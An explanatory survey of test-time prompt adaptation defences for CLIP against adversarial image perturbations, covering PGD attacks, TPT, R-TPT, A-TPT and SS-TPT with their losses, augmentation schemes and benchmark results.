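# Test-time prompt adaptation of CLIP against adversarial perturbations

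## CLIP, adversarial images and prompts tuned for each input

Test-time prompt adaptation is a family of defences for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short pieces of text. An attacker can make CLIP name the wrong object by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. When CLIP classifies an image or a small batch, the defences adjust a few numbers that encode the wording around the class names (in some methods, extra inputs to the image side). They need no labels and leave the model's weights unchanged. Researchers first developed the technique to help CLIP with sketches, odd photographs and other images unlike its training data, and later used it against deliberate attacks.

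### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called features, in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs and lowered it for all the mismatched ones.

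A model with this training can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise, which the field calls zero-shot classification. The user writes one short text per class, usually "a photo of a [class]", and the text encoder turns each text into a feature $g_c$. The image encoder turns the image $x$ into a feature $f$. CLIP then compares $f$ with every $g_c$ and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

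$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f, g_c)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp\left(\cos(f, g_j)/\tau\right)}, \qquad \tau = 0.01.$$

CLIP predicts the class with the highest probability. The constant $\tau$, the temperature, has a large effect on these probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a cat", and these are the only two classes. With a temperature of 1, the model would assign the dog a probability of 51%. With a temperature of 0.01, the gap is multiplied by a hundred and the probability rises to 95%. A difference of a few hundredths in cosine similarity can therefore make CLIP very confident, and a similarly small shift in the image feature can make it just as confident in a different class.

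The words around the class name, called the prompt, affect accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that "a photo of a" raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, by 1.3% over the bare class name. This is partly because class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Captions on the internet are also seldom a single word, so a bare label is unlike most of the training data. Averaging the text features of 80 different prompts added a further 3.5%.

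CLIP's text features are the weights of a linear classifier, and the prompt helps set them. Changing the prompt moves the boundaries between classes but leaves the image feature unchanged. CLIP ordinarily computes the text features once per set of classes and reuses them for every image, but a method that tunes the text prompt separately for each image has to recompute them each time.

### Adversarial images

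Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. Take a classifier with class scores $g_1, \dots, g_K$ and an image $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$. An altered image $z$ is adversarial for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, z) \le \epsilon.$$

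For the attacks on CLIP considered here, the distance $d$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Digital images normally store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 4.

The most common way to find such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Kim and Um (2026), in *SS-TPT*, describe as the standard benchmark for an attacker with full access to the model. PGD begins at the image, or at a random point close to it, and works out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the classification loss. It moves each value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls the result back inside the budget and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) has the update in one line:

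$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $J$ is the loss for the true label $y$, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the set of permitted images.

PGD can fail even against a weak defence if its step size is badly chosen or if the gradient of its loss vanishes because the classifier is very confident. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid these failures. It runs four attacks with no parameters for the user to set: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it brought robust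 accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under attack) below the figure in the original paper, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but did not claim that it is the strongest attack.

Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance even to plain PGD. In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked the ViT-B/16 version with 100 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 4/255. This version's image encoder is a transformer that reads the picture in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 0.0% on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects in 100 classes, and also fell to 0.0% on pets, cars, flowers, textures, satellite images and human actions. The larger ViT-L/14 dropped from 95.2% to 0.1% on Caltech101. A weaker attack, with seven steps and a budget of 1/255, still reduced the accuracy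 of the ResNet-50 version, which uses an older convolutional image encoder, from 58.2% to 0.1% on ImageNet.

On Aircraft, a set of photographs of aircraft models, CLIP's accuracy is 23.9% both before and after the attack. Accuracy on this dataset is also unchanged for every other method in the comparison and every version of CLIP. The most likely explanation is that the attack never took effect there. The published average robust accuracy of 3.0% for CLIP ViT-B/16 over eight datasets comes from Aircraft alone, and Aircraft also adds about three points to the averages of the defended systems on that model.

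### Test-time prompt tuning

The defences build on test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method that was not designed to handle adversarial images. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* to find a better prompt than "a photo of a" for each image, using only the image itself. TPT tunes the four tokens of that phrase. CLIP's base-size text encoder represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers, and TPT treats these roughly two thousand numbers as free parameters. After tuning, the vectors need not correspond to real words.

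Without a label there is no right answer to train towards, so TPT uses agreement between different versions of the image in its place. It makes 63 random crops of the picture, resizes them and adds the original, which gives 64 views. CLIP classifies all of them with the starting prompt. Some crops will have missed the object altogether and show only sky or grass, and on those CLIP's probabilities tend to spread over many classes. TPT measures the spread by the entropy of each prediction and keeps the tenth of the views with the lowest entropy, about six of them. It averages their predictions into a single distribution $\bar{p}$ and computes the entropy of that average, the marginal entropy:

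$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar{p}(c)\log \bar{p}(c), \qquad \bar{p}(c) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x_i \in B} p(c \mid x_i),$$

where $B$ is the set of selected views. The value is low only when the views are confident and also agree. If one view gives "dog" with certainty and another "cat" with certainty, neither has any entropy of its own, but their average is an even split and the loss is high.

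TPT then takes one gradient step on the four tokens to reduce this loss, using the AdamW optimiser (a common variant of gradient descent) with a learning rate of 0.005. It classifies the original image with the new prompt, then resets the prompt to "a photo of a" for the next image. Shu and colleagues found that a second step added only 0.4% to average accuracy and that further steps added nothing significant.

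They left the encoders unchanged because CLIP's breadth comes from its pre-training, and earlier work had found that adjusting the weights for a narrow task can damage that breadth. To check, they used the same kind of test-time objective to tune the whole model, the text encoder, the image encoder and the prompt in turn. Tuning the prompt raised accuracy the most, and tuning the image encoder did worst.

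TPT works moderately well on the problem it was built for. Shu and colleagues tested it on four variants of ImageNet: a newly collected test set, a set of artistic renditions, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies. TPT raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.8%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.9% to 54.8%. ImageNet-A was introduced as a set of "natural adversarial examples", but its photographs haven't been altered to fool a model, so a gain on them doesn't show whether TPT helps against PGD.

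Sheng and colleagues supplied that evidence. They computed the perturbation on CLIP before any adaptation, then gave the resulting image to each method. They justify this undefended-model attack by arguing that an attacker can download CLIP but will not know what a particular deployer has added. The attack is also easier to defend against, because the attacker does not try to anticipate the prompt update. Unless the text says otherwise, the robust accuracies below come from attacks of this kind.

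TPT fails even so. The table gives averages over the seven datasets other than Aircraft, calculated from the individual results of Sheng and colleagues.

| Model and budget | CLIP, clean | CLIP, attacked | TPT, clean | TPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 58.5% | 0.5% | 60.6% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 66.7% | 0.0% | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 74.6% | 0.0% | 75.2% | 0.0% |

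In this independent test, TPT still improves clean accuracy by between half a point and two points, but its robust accuracy is close to zero. One reason is the loss, since CLIP can be confidently wrong about an attacked image, which then passes TPT's filter. Another is that the attack moves the image feature a long way from its proper class, while one small step on four tokens shifts the class boundaries only slightly. In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues computed attacks using different wordings, among them "art of the [class]" and "a toy [class]", and the images still fooled CLIP. This suggests that a slight change to the prompt is unlikely to stop an attack, since a complete change of wording did not.

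TPT does a little better against some other attacks. Sheng and colleagues also tried Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and FGSM. Averaged over the three, TPT's accuracy was 12.9% on flowers and 22.6% on textures, compared with 2.0% and 7.8% for CLIP alone. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and FGSM takes a single step. These attacks probably leave images closer to the boundary than PGD does, close enough for a small adjustment to restore the correct class for some of them.

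### Prompts trained before deployment

CoOp, an earlier prompt tuning method that Shu and colleagues used for comparison, learns one prompt from labelled images of the task before test time and then keeps it fixed. With 16 labelled images per class, it beat TPT on ImageNet itself, 71.5% to 69.0% for ViT-B/16. But the learned prompt transfers poorly to other tasks. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a CoOp prompt trained on textures scored 33.4% on flowers, while the plain handwritten prompt scored 61.8%.

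Adversarial prompt tuning is the same idea with an attacker inside the training loop. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, write its objective as

$$\arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(\mathcal{I}(x', P_v),\, \mathcal{T}(y, P_t)\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ are the image and text encoders, and the prompt $P$ may have a visual part $P_v$, a textual part $P_t$ or both. The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted version of each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the prompt so that CLIP still matches that version with the right label $y$. The prompt is fixed after training and is the same for every test image. The main practical difficulty is that training requires labels, so someone has to annotate data for each new task. Wang and colleagues add that the learned prompts depend on the training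 distribution and often reduce the model's general ability. Later methods try to limit this loss of ability. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) introduced one called CAPT, which learns prompts for both encoders and uses the original CLIP to preserve accuracy on clean images, but it also learns its prompts before test time.

It is hard to say which approach gives more protection. Sheng and colleagues compared them on ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with coarser image patches, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. APT, an adversarially trained prompt, reached only 5.8% accuracy on clean images and 1.3% under attack when used with ordinary CLIP weights. With TeCoA, a copy of CLIP whose weights had already been adversarially trained, it reached 40.2% clean and 38.9% robust accuracy. R-TPT, their own test-time successor to TPT, reached 57.1% clean and 36.6% robust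 accuracy without labelled data. On these figures, the trained defence is 2.3 percentage points more accurate than R-TPT under attack but 16.9 points less accurate on clean images.

The robust accuracies for the trained models seem too high, however. In this comparison, TeCoA alone drops only from 33.4% to 32.2% under attack. Elsewhere in the same paper, what appears to be the same model, with the same clean accuracy on every dataset, drops from 33.4% to 13.1% at the same budget. The difference would make sense if the first attacks were generated using ordinary CLIP and the second using TeCoA itself. An image made to fool one set of weights may not fool another, so the 38.9% for APT with TeCoA is probably weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has the weights in use.

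Adversarial training and test-time tuning can be combined. TAPT starts with a prompt trained adversarially on ImageNet, then tunes it again for each test image or batch. Test-time methods can also be applied to a model whose weights were adversarially trained. In the harder of the two tests, Sheng and colleagues found that adding TPT to TeCoA raised average robust accuracy from 13.1% to 17.1%, while adding R-TPT instead raised it to 21.7%. TeCoA's clean accuracy, already far below ordinary CLIP's 57.4%, fell from 33.4% to 32.7% with TPT and to 30.9% with R-TPT.

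## Making and selecting augmented views

TPT uses its crops only to tune the prompt, then classifies the original view, which still contains the whole perturbation. Later defences also use the crops for the final prediction. This helps only if the attack fails on the crops and they still show the object.

### Why transforming an image weakens an attack

The effect of each pixel change PGD makes depends on the pixel's position. A crop or a flip moves the pixels, and resizing also blends neighbouring ones. The object usually remains recognisable, but the perturbation no longer has the arrangement that the attacker optimised. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this reasoning for their defence, RITA, in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*.

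Zhu and colleagues' evidence includes two plots of CLIP's image features, with points coloured by true class. The classes are thoroughly mixed in the plot of attacked images, but partly separate again in the plot of augmented views made from attacked images. They also measured, for each class of Caltech101 and of the texture dataset, how far CLIP's matching of image features to class texts was from the correct answer. This distance was large and varied widely for the attacked originals, and was smaller and more uniform for the views. But these views had already passed a confidence filter, so a typical crop is probably worse. Zhu and colleagues also note that the attack still dominates some views.

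Sheng and colleagues tested averaging the predictions of all views without tuning anything. With ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 1/255, this raised average robust accuracy from 0.5% to 44.8% over the seven datasets other than Aircraft.

As expected, this benefit is smaller against DI²-FGSM, an attack that randomly transforms the image at each step while it builds the perturbation. With ViT-B/16 and a budget of 1/255, Zhu and colleagues found that plain averaging scored 51.6% under PGD but 45.7% under DI²-FGSM. The perturbations from DI²-FGSM seem to survive cropping better. The attack isn't simply stronger, since undefended CLIP scored slightly higher under it (4.9%) than under PGD (1.8%).

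### Types of augmentation

AugMix is the most common augmentation after TPT's random crops. It puts an image through several short chains of simple operations, such as rotation and contrast changes, then blends the results with the original image in random proportions. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) used it for R-TPT and every other method in its comparison. Because the blend includes the original image, part of the perturbation stays in place unless the method also crops the image. Zhu and colleagues describe RITA's augmentations as random cropping, resizing and flipping in one place and as AugMix-based in another. These are compatible if RITA crops first and then applies AugMix.

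SS-TPT, the defence by Kim and Um, also uses a set of much weaker augmentations to help score each view's quality. It makes one slightly altered copy of each view and measures how much CLIP's prediction changes. Kim and Um removed these augmentations one at a time on Caltech101, using ResNet-50, 15 augmented views and PGD with a budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy was 81.0% with all of them included.

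| Augmentation | Range | Applied | Robust accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift and rescaling | up to 5°, 4% and 8% | always | 77.2% |
| Colour changes | up to 0.08, or 0.02 for hue | half the time | 79.9% |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation 0.5 to 1.2 | half the time | 79.7% |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation up to 0.02 | half the time | 80.2% |

Removing the geometric changes hurts performance the most, which fits the idea that moving pixels disrupts a perturbation more than recolouring them. Another possible reason is that each of the other three augmentations applies only half the time, so without the geometric changes about one copy in eight would be identical to its view. That view would then look perfectly stable however bad it was.

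Adding a horizontal flip lowered robust accuracy by half a point, to 80.5%. Kim and Um suggest that flipping can change the meaning of some images, such as those containing text. This is plausible, but the drop amounts to only about 12 of the 2,465 test images.

### Selecting views by confidence

Most of these methods, including R-TPT and A-TPT (the method of Hai and colleagues), keep TPT's low-entropy filter for the prompt update, and SS-TPT selects the three most confident views. The filter is useful even under attack. When Kim and Um used all views instead of the selected ones in SS-TPT's consistency term, robust accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 81.0% to 79.1%.

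The filter also tends to admit the attacked original, because CLIP often gives the wrong class a very high probability. Suppose a picture of a dog can be classified only as "cat" or "dog". CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 99% for the attacked original and "dog" a probability of 80% for a good crop. The entropies are about 0.06 and 0.50, so the filter admits the attacked original first. Sheng and colleagues identify this as a weakness of TPT, because the original then distorts the average prediction that TPT uses to tune the prompt.

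A stricter filter would make the problem worse. If the attacked original is selected, it makes up a sixth of an average over six views but a third of an average over three. A filter that kept a single view would often keep only the attacked original.

Kim and Um's comparison of reference views supports this. SS-TPT's consistency term pulls each view's prediction towards a reference prediction, and they tried six ways of choosing that reference on Caltech101:

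- a view picked at random
- the plain average of all views
- the most confident view
- the view with the highest quality score
- an average weighted by quality score
- the same weighted average, leaving out the view being adjusted

Of the six references tested, the most confident view gave the lowest robust accuracy, below that of a random view. A random choice is usually an augmented view, whereas choosing by confidence probably favours the attacked original. All three options based on the quality score did much better, and the average that leaves out the view being adjusted did best. The experiment covered one dataset and tested the choice of reference, not the filter itself. SS-TPT still uses entropy to select its three views for tuning, but then weights them by quality.

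### A-TPT: augmentation guided by attention

Random augmentation can also remove the detail that identifies the class. Two breeds of cat may differ only around the face, so a crop of the body helps little even if the attack doesn't affect it. Hai and colleagues designed A-TPT (ICML 2026) to protect such regions. It finds the parts of the image that are important for CLIP's prediction, changes the rest more heavily, tunes the prompt on the resulting views and weights their predictions.

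A-TPT finds the important regions from the image encoder's attention. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a vector called a token, with one extra token for the whole image. In each layer, or block, an attention matrix $\mathbf{A}^{(b)}$ contains the weight each token gives to the others. An existing technique, gradient attention rollout, multiplies each entry of this matrix by the gradient of a chosen class score and combines the results across layers into a map of the image. Hai and colleagues found that these maps broke up into scattered peaks on attacked images.

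They therefore give each token a single weight:

$$\mathbf{W}^{(b)} = \mathcal{N}\left(\left[\langle \mathbf{T}^{(b)}, \nabla_{\mathbf{T}^{(b)}} S\rangle\right]_+\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{A}}^{(b)} = \mathbf{I} + E_h\left(\mathbf{A}^{(b)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{W}^{(b)})\right)^+ .$$

Here $\mathbf{T}^{(b)}$ holds the tokens entering block $b$, and $S$ is the score of the chosen class. The inner product estimates how much each token contributes to that score. The method sets negative values to zero, and $\mathcal{N}$ scales the rest to sum to one. These weights scale the columns of the attention matrix, $E_h$ averages over the layer's attention heads, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. A-TPT uses only the last two layers, multiplying the final layer's matrix by the average of the two. The row for the whole-image token gives the attention map.

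Hai and colleagues' proof does little to show that the new weights are more stable. It shows that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the old gradient by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, and that the new weights change by at most another constant times $\epsilon$. Hai and colleagues don't compare the two constants, so the evidence for the new weights comes from the experiments. The map also depends on the class chosen for $S$. If this is CLIP's top prediction, it will usually be wrong on an attacked image, and the map will help only if CLIP relies on the same part of the picture for the wrong class as for the right one. That is plausible for two breeds of dog, but less so for unrelated classes.

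To create the views, A-TPT makes a gently altered version $b_i$, using random flips and a centre crop, and a heavily altered version $\tilde{x}_i$, using AugMix. It marks the fifth of the image with the highest attention and blends the two versions:

$$x_i = (1-\lambda)\odot b_i + \lambda \odot \tilde{x}_i .$$

The mixing strength $\lambda$ has one value inside the marked region and another outside. It should be low inside, so that important details stay close to the gentle version, but the published settings are 0.8 for high-attention regions and 0.2 elsewhere. In this formula, those values would alter the important regions most. Either the settings or the formula probably contains a misprint, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code.

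A-TPT then selects views and takes one gradient step on the prompt with the same settings as TPT. To combine the selected views, it measures how fragmented each attention map is by its total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring patches:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathbf{A}) = \sum_{u,v} |A_{u+1,v} - A_{u,v}| + \sum_{u,v} |A_{u,v+1} - A_{u,v}|, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\mathrm{TV}(\mathbf{A}(x_i))}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\mathrm{TV}(\mathbf{A}(x_j))}} .$$

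The weights $w_i$ multiply the views' predictions. Suppose a map spreads a total attention of 1 evenly over a two-by-two block of patches away from the edge. Its total variation is 2. If the same four patches are scattered, the total variation is 4, and the view gets about a seventh of the weight it would get with the compact block. A perfectly even map has a total variation of zero, so it would get the most weight even though it doesn't pick out any object. The measure therefore depends on bad views having fragmented maps, which Hai and colleagues report seeing in practice.

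A-TPT was tested on eight datasets against 100-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255, with the prompt tuned only after the attack was complete. The table gives average accuracy. "TPT with averaging" tunes the prompt and then averages the selected views equally. MTA doesn't tune a prompt but looks for the densest cluster of view features.

| Method | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, attacked | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, attacked |
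|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% |
| TPT with averaging | 58.4% | 31.9% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| MTA | 62.4% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| R-TPT | 61.1% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 35.3% |
| A-TPT | 63.0% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 40.3% |

A-TPT is more robust than R-TPT by 5.8 points on ViT-B/16 and 5.0 on ViT-B/32, and it is slightly more accurate than CLIP on clean images. It also beats R-TPT under Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and FGSM. On ViT-B/32, it averages 55.4% on flowers and 39.9% on textures across the three attacks, compared with 51.8% and 34.2% for R-TPT.

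The results on individual datasets only partly support the idea that A-TPT works by protecting fine details. On ViT-B/16 under attack, its lead over R-TPT is 10.3 points on pets and 8.0 on flowers, which fits that idea. But the lead is only 4.5 points on cars and 1.9 on aircraft, where classes also differ in small parts, and it is 8.5 on human actions, which aren't especially fine-grained. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a one-step attack at 1/255, A-TPT barely leads, with 48.2% to R-TPT's 47.7%. This may be partly because ResNet-50 has only one attention layer for A-TPT to use.

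Hai and colleagues also removed parts of the method on ViT-B/16:

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation, equal weights | 58.4% | 31.8% |
| Guided augmentation and TV weights, original attention maps | 59.1% | 32.3% |
| New attention maps, TV weights only | 62.4% | 38.1% |
| New attention maps, guided augmentation only | 62.7% | 41.6% |
| Full A-TPT | 63.0% | 45.7% |

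Guided augmentation and weighting together add 13.9 points of robust accuracy with the new attention maps, but only half a point with the original maps. This result supports the change of maps much better than the proof does. Guided augmentation contributes more than weighting, so improving the views before combining them seems worthwhile. Every version in the table includes the prompt update, so the experiment doesn't show how much the update itself contributes.

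A-TPT also appears to match the best adversarially trained model in the paper, FARE, a CLIP model with an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder. Both have 40.3% robust accuracy on ViT-B/32, but FARE has only 42.2% clean accuracy. However, the paper's comparison includes the same suspiciously high figures for TeCoA as the comparison by Sheng and colleagues, so FARE's robust accuracy may also be inflated.

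### When the views lose the subject

Crops that show only background can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Sheng and colleagues give them as one reason not to trust every view equally, and Hai and colleagues found such crops among the views that A-TPT weighted below 0.01.

The clearest losses are on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land use. Sheng and colleagues found that plain averaging lowered clean accuracy from 23.7% to 16.7% with ResNet-50, and Kim and Um found a drop from 42.2% to 29.0% with ViT-B/16. This is probably because a small feature can decide the class. For example, a crop of a motorway image that misses the road may look like farmland.

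Plain averaging reduces accuracy less on textures. Clean accuracy fell from 40.4% to 37.1% with ResNet-50, but only from 44.4% to 44.0% with ViT-B/16. Most crops of a woven cloth still show the weave, although enlarging a crop changes the weave's apparent scale.

On satellite images, accuracy falls because the crops' predictions count toward the final prediction, not because the prompt is tuned on the crops. TPT tunes the prompt on crops but predicts from the original image alone, and it raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 23.7% to 28.4%. Under attack, however, the original is the least trustworthy view, so a method can't rely on it alone.

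On EuroSAT, better views prevent the loss of clean accuracy but don't give much protection against attack. With ViT-B/16, A-TPT keeps CLIP's 42.2% clean accuracy, while R-TPT falls to 34.7%. Under attack, A-TPT scores 13.1% and R-TPT 8.5%, while random guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%. Zhu and colleagues changed RITA's settings for EuroSAT, using 32 views instead of the usual 64 and, for ViT-B/16, leaving out the class descriptions normally added to the prompts. Someone using RITA on unfamiliar images would not know in advance whether to make the same changes.

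## Choosing what the prompt update minimises

After a defence selects its views, it needs a loss for the prompt update. TPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT all take one gradient step on the same four tokens, but their losses treat disagreement between views differently. Penalising disagreement makes sense when every view shows the same object and none has been tampered with. Under attack, the selected views usually include the attacked original, and the penalty can pull the good views towards the wrong class predicted for the original.

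### The two parts of marginal entropy

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) introduced marginal entropy as a loss for adapting all of a classifier's weights to one test image. The loss encourages confidence and agreement between views, and Zhang and colleagues thought these two aims could not easily be separated. Sheng and colleagues showed, when designing R-TPT, that the loss splits exactly into these two parts.

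Let $p^i$ be the prediction for view $i$, $n$ the number of selected views and $\bar{p}$ their average prediction. The factor $\bar{p}_c$ outside the logarithm is an average over views, so

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_c p^i_c \log \bar{p}_c .$$

Replacing $\log \bar{p}_c$ with $\log p^i_c - \log (p^i_c/\bar{p}_c)$ gives

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p^i)}_{\text{pointwise entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(p^i \,\|\, \bar{p})}_{\text{consistency term}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

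Pointwise entropy measures how uncertain the prediction for each view is. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the consistency term measures how far the views' predictions are from their average.

Suppose there are two classes, class 1 is correct, and the defence has selected the attacked original and two augmented views. With natural logarithms, the values are:

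| View | Class 1 | Class 2 | Entropy | KL from the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked original | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.487 |
| First augmented view | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.138 |
| Second augmented view | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.052 |
| Mean of the three | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.461 | 0.225 |

The marginal entropy is 0.461 + 0.225 = 0.686. Two of the three views give the correct class, but the average favours the wrong one because the prediction on the original image is much more confident.

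A change to the prompt affects all the views. Suppose it shifts the logit of class 1 relative to class 2 by 0.5 in every view. A logit is a cosine similarity divided by the temperature, which is 0.01 in CLIP, so the gap between the two similarities only has to change by 0.005. The next table shows the effect of a shift in each direction.

| | Start | Shift towards class 1 (correct) | Shift towards class 2 (wrong) |
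|---|---|---|---|
| Original, probability of class 1 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| First augmented view | 70.0% | 79.4% | 58.6% |
| Second augmented view | 60.0% | 71.2% | 47.6% |
| Average prediction | 44.0% | 51.3% | 35.8% |
| Marginal entropy | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.652 |
| Pointwise entropy | 0.461 | 0.418 | 0.479 |
| Consistency term | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.174 |

Minimising marginal entropy moves the prompt the wrong way here because of the consistency term, which penalises disagreement between views. The prediction for the original view barely changes whichever way the prompt moves, so the easiest way to reduce disagreement is to make the two good views less sure of the correct class. Pointwise entropy doesn't include this term, and minimising it moves the prompt the right way.

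Real views won't all shift by the same amount, but assuming they do is reasonable for crops of one picture. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) found that in TPT-style updates on images without attacks, the views influence the prompt almost entirely along a single direction. An attacked original has a less typical image feature, so it may shift differently from the crops.

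### Keeping or dropping the consistency term

TPT and *TAME* (2026) both minimise an entropy across selected views. Shu and colleagues did not design TPT to defend against attacks. *TAME*, a later defence, adds a term that aligns the views' embeddings with stored statistics.

The gradient shows how the attacked original affects this loss. For the logit $z_{ic}$ of view $i$ and class $c$, Sukumar and Thayasiyam derive

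$$\frac{\partial H(\bar{p})}{\partial z_{ic}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} p^i_c\, p^i_{c'} \log\frac{\bar{p}_c}{\bar{p}_{c'}} .$$

For each pair of classes, the logarithm sets the direction in which the loss pushes the views, and this depends only on which class has the higher average probability. The product $p^i_c\,p^i_{c'}$ sets how strongly the loss pushes view $i$, and it is close to zero unless that view gives both classes substantial probability. In the example, class 2 has the higher average probability, so the loss pushes every view towards class 2. The products are 0.02 for the original and 0.21 and 0.24 for the augmented views, so the loss pushes the two good views more than ten times as strongly as the original.

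Sukumar and Thayasiyam note that a completely certain view contributes nothing to the update, so a confidence filter keeps the views that contribute least. A confident attacked original can still do harm, because although its own logits have no gradient, it affects the average, which sets the direction for all the other views.

R-TPT drops the consistency term and minimises pointwise entropy alone:

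$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p^i).$$

Sheng and colleagues argue that the term does little on clean images, because the selected views are already similar, and causes conflict under attack, because the original image distorts the average. They expect minimising pointwise entropy to act mainly on the augmented views, which are less certain, and not on the original.

The gradient of one view's entropy, which *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes out in full, supports part of this:

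$$\frac{\partial H(p^i)}{\partial z_{ic}} = -p^i_c\left(\log p^i_c + H(p^i)\right).$$

Each view's pull depends only on its own prediction, so the original can no longer set the direction for the others. With two classes, the size of the pull is $p(1-p)\,|\log(p/(1-p))|$. This is zero when the prediction is evenly split, peaks at 0.22 when it is about 82% confident, and falls back to zero as it approaches certainty. In the example, the two augmented views pull towards the correct class with strengths 0.18 and 0.10, and the original pulls towards the wrong class with strength 0.08. The net pull is towards the correct class, but the original still pulls nearly as strongly as the second augmented view.

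At 99.99% confidence, the original's pull would be below 0.001. R-TPT's loss therefore makes an attacked image's pull negligible only if the attack has made CLIP almost certain. An attacker who knew about R-TPT might do better to stop at around 80% confidence, although the original would then also count for less in the final average.

Dropping the term also changes the direction of the update only in some cases. Suppose the original still gives the wrong class 98%, and the augmented views all give the correct class the same probability. With two augmented views, the losses push in opposite directions when that probability is between about 54% and 74%. Above 74%, the average already favours the correct class, so TPT's loss also pushes towards it. TPT usually selects about six views, and with the original and five augmented views, the range shrinks to about 52% to 60%. With many classes, the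 original may be even less likely to put the attacker's class ahead in the average. If five augmented views each give the correct class 30% and spread the rest thinly over the other classes, the correct class gets 25% of the average and the attacker's class only a little over 16%.

With more than two classes, marginal entropy does not always bring views closer together either. Suppose the average is 50% dog, 30% cat and 20% fox, and one view gives 60% to cat, 39% to fox and 1% to dog. Because this view gives dog so little probability, the comparison of cat with fox affects its update most. The average gives cat a higher probability than fox, so the update makes the view more confident in cat, even though dog is the most probable class in the average. Sukumar and Thayasiyam derived the general condition for this and found it correct in all 279 dissenting views they checked.

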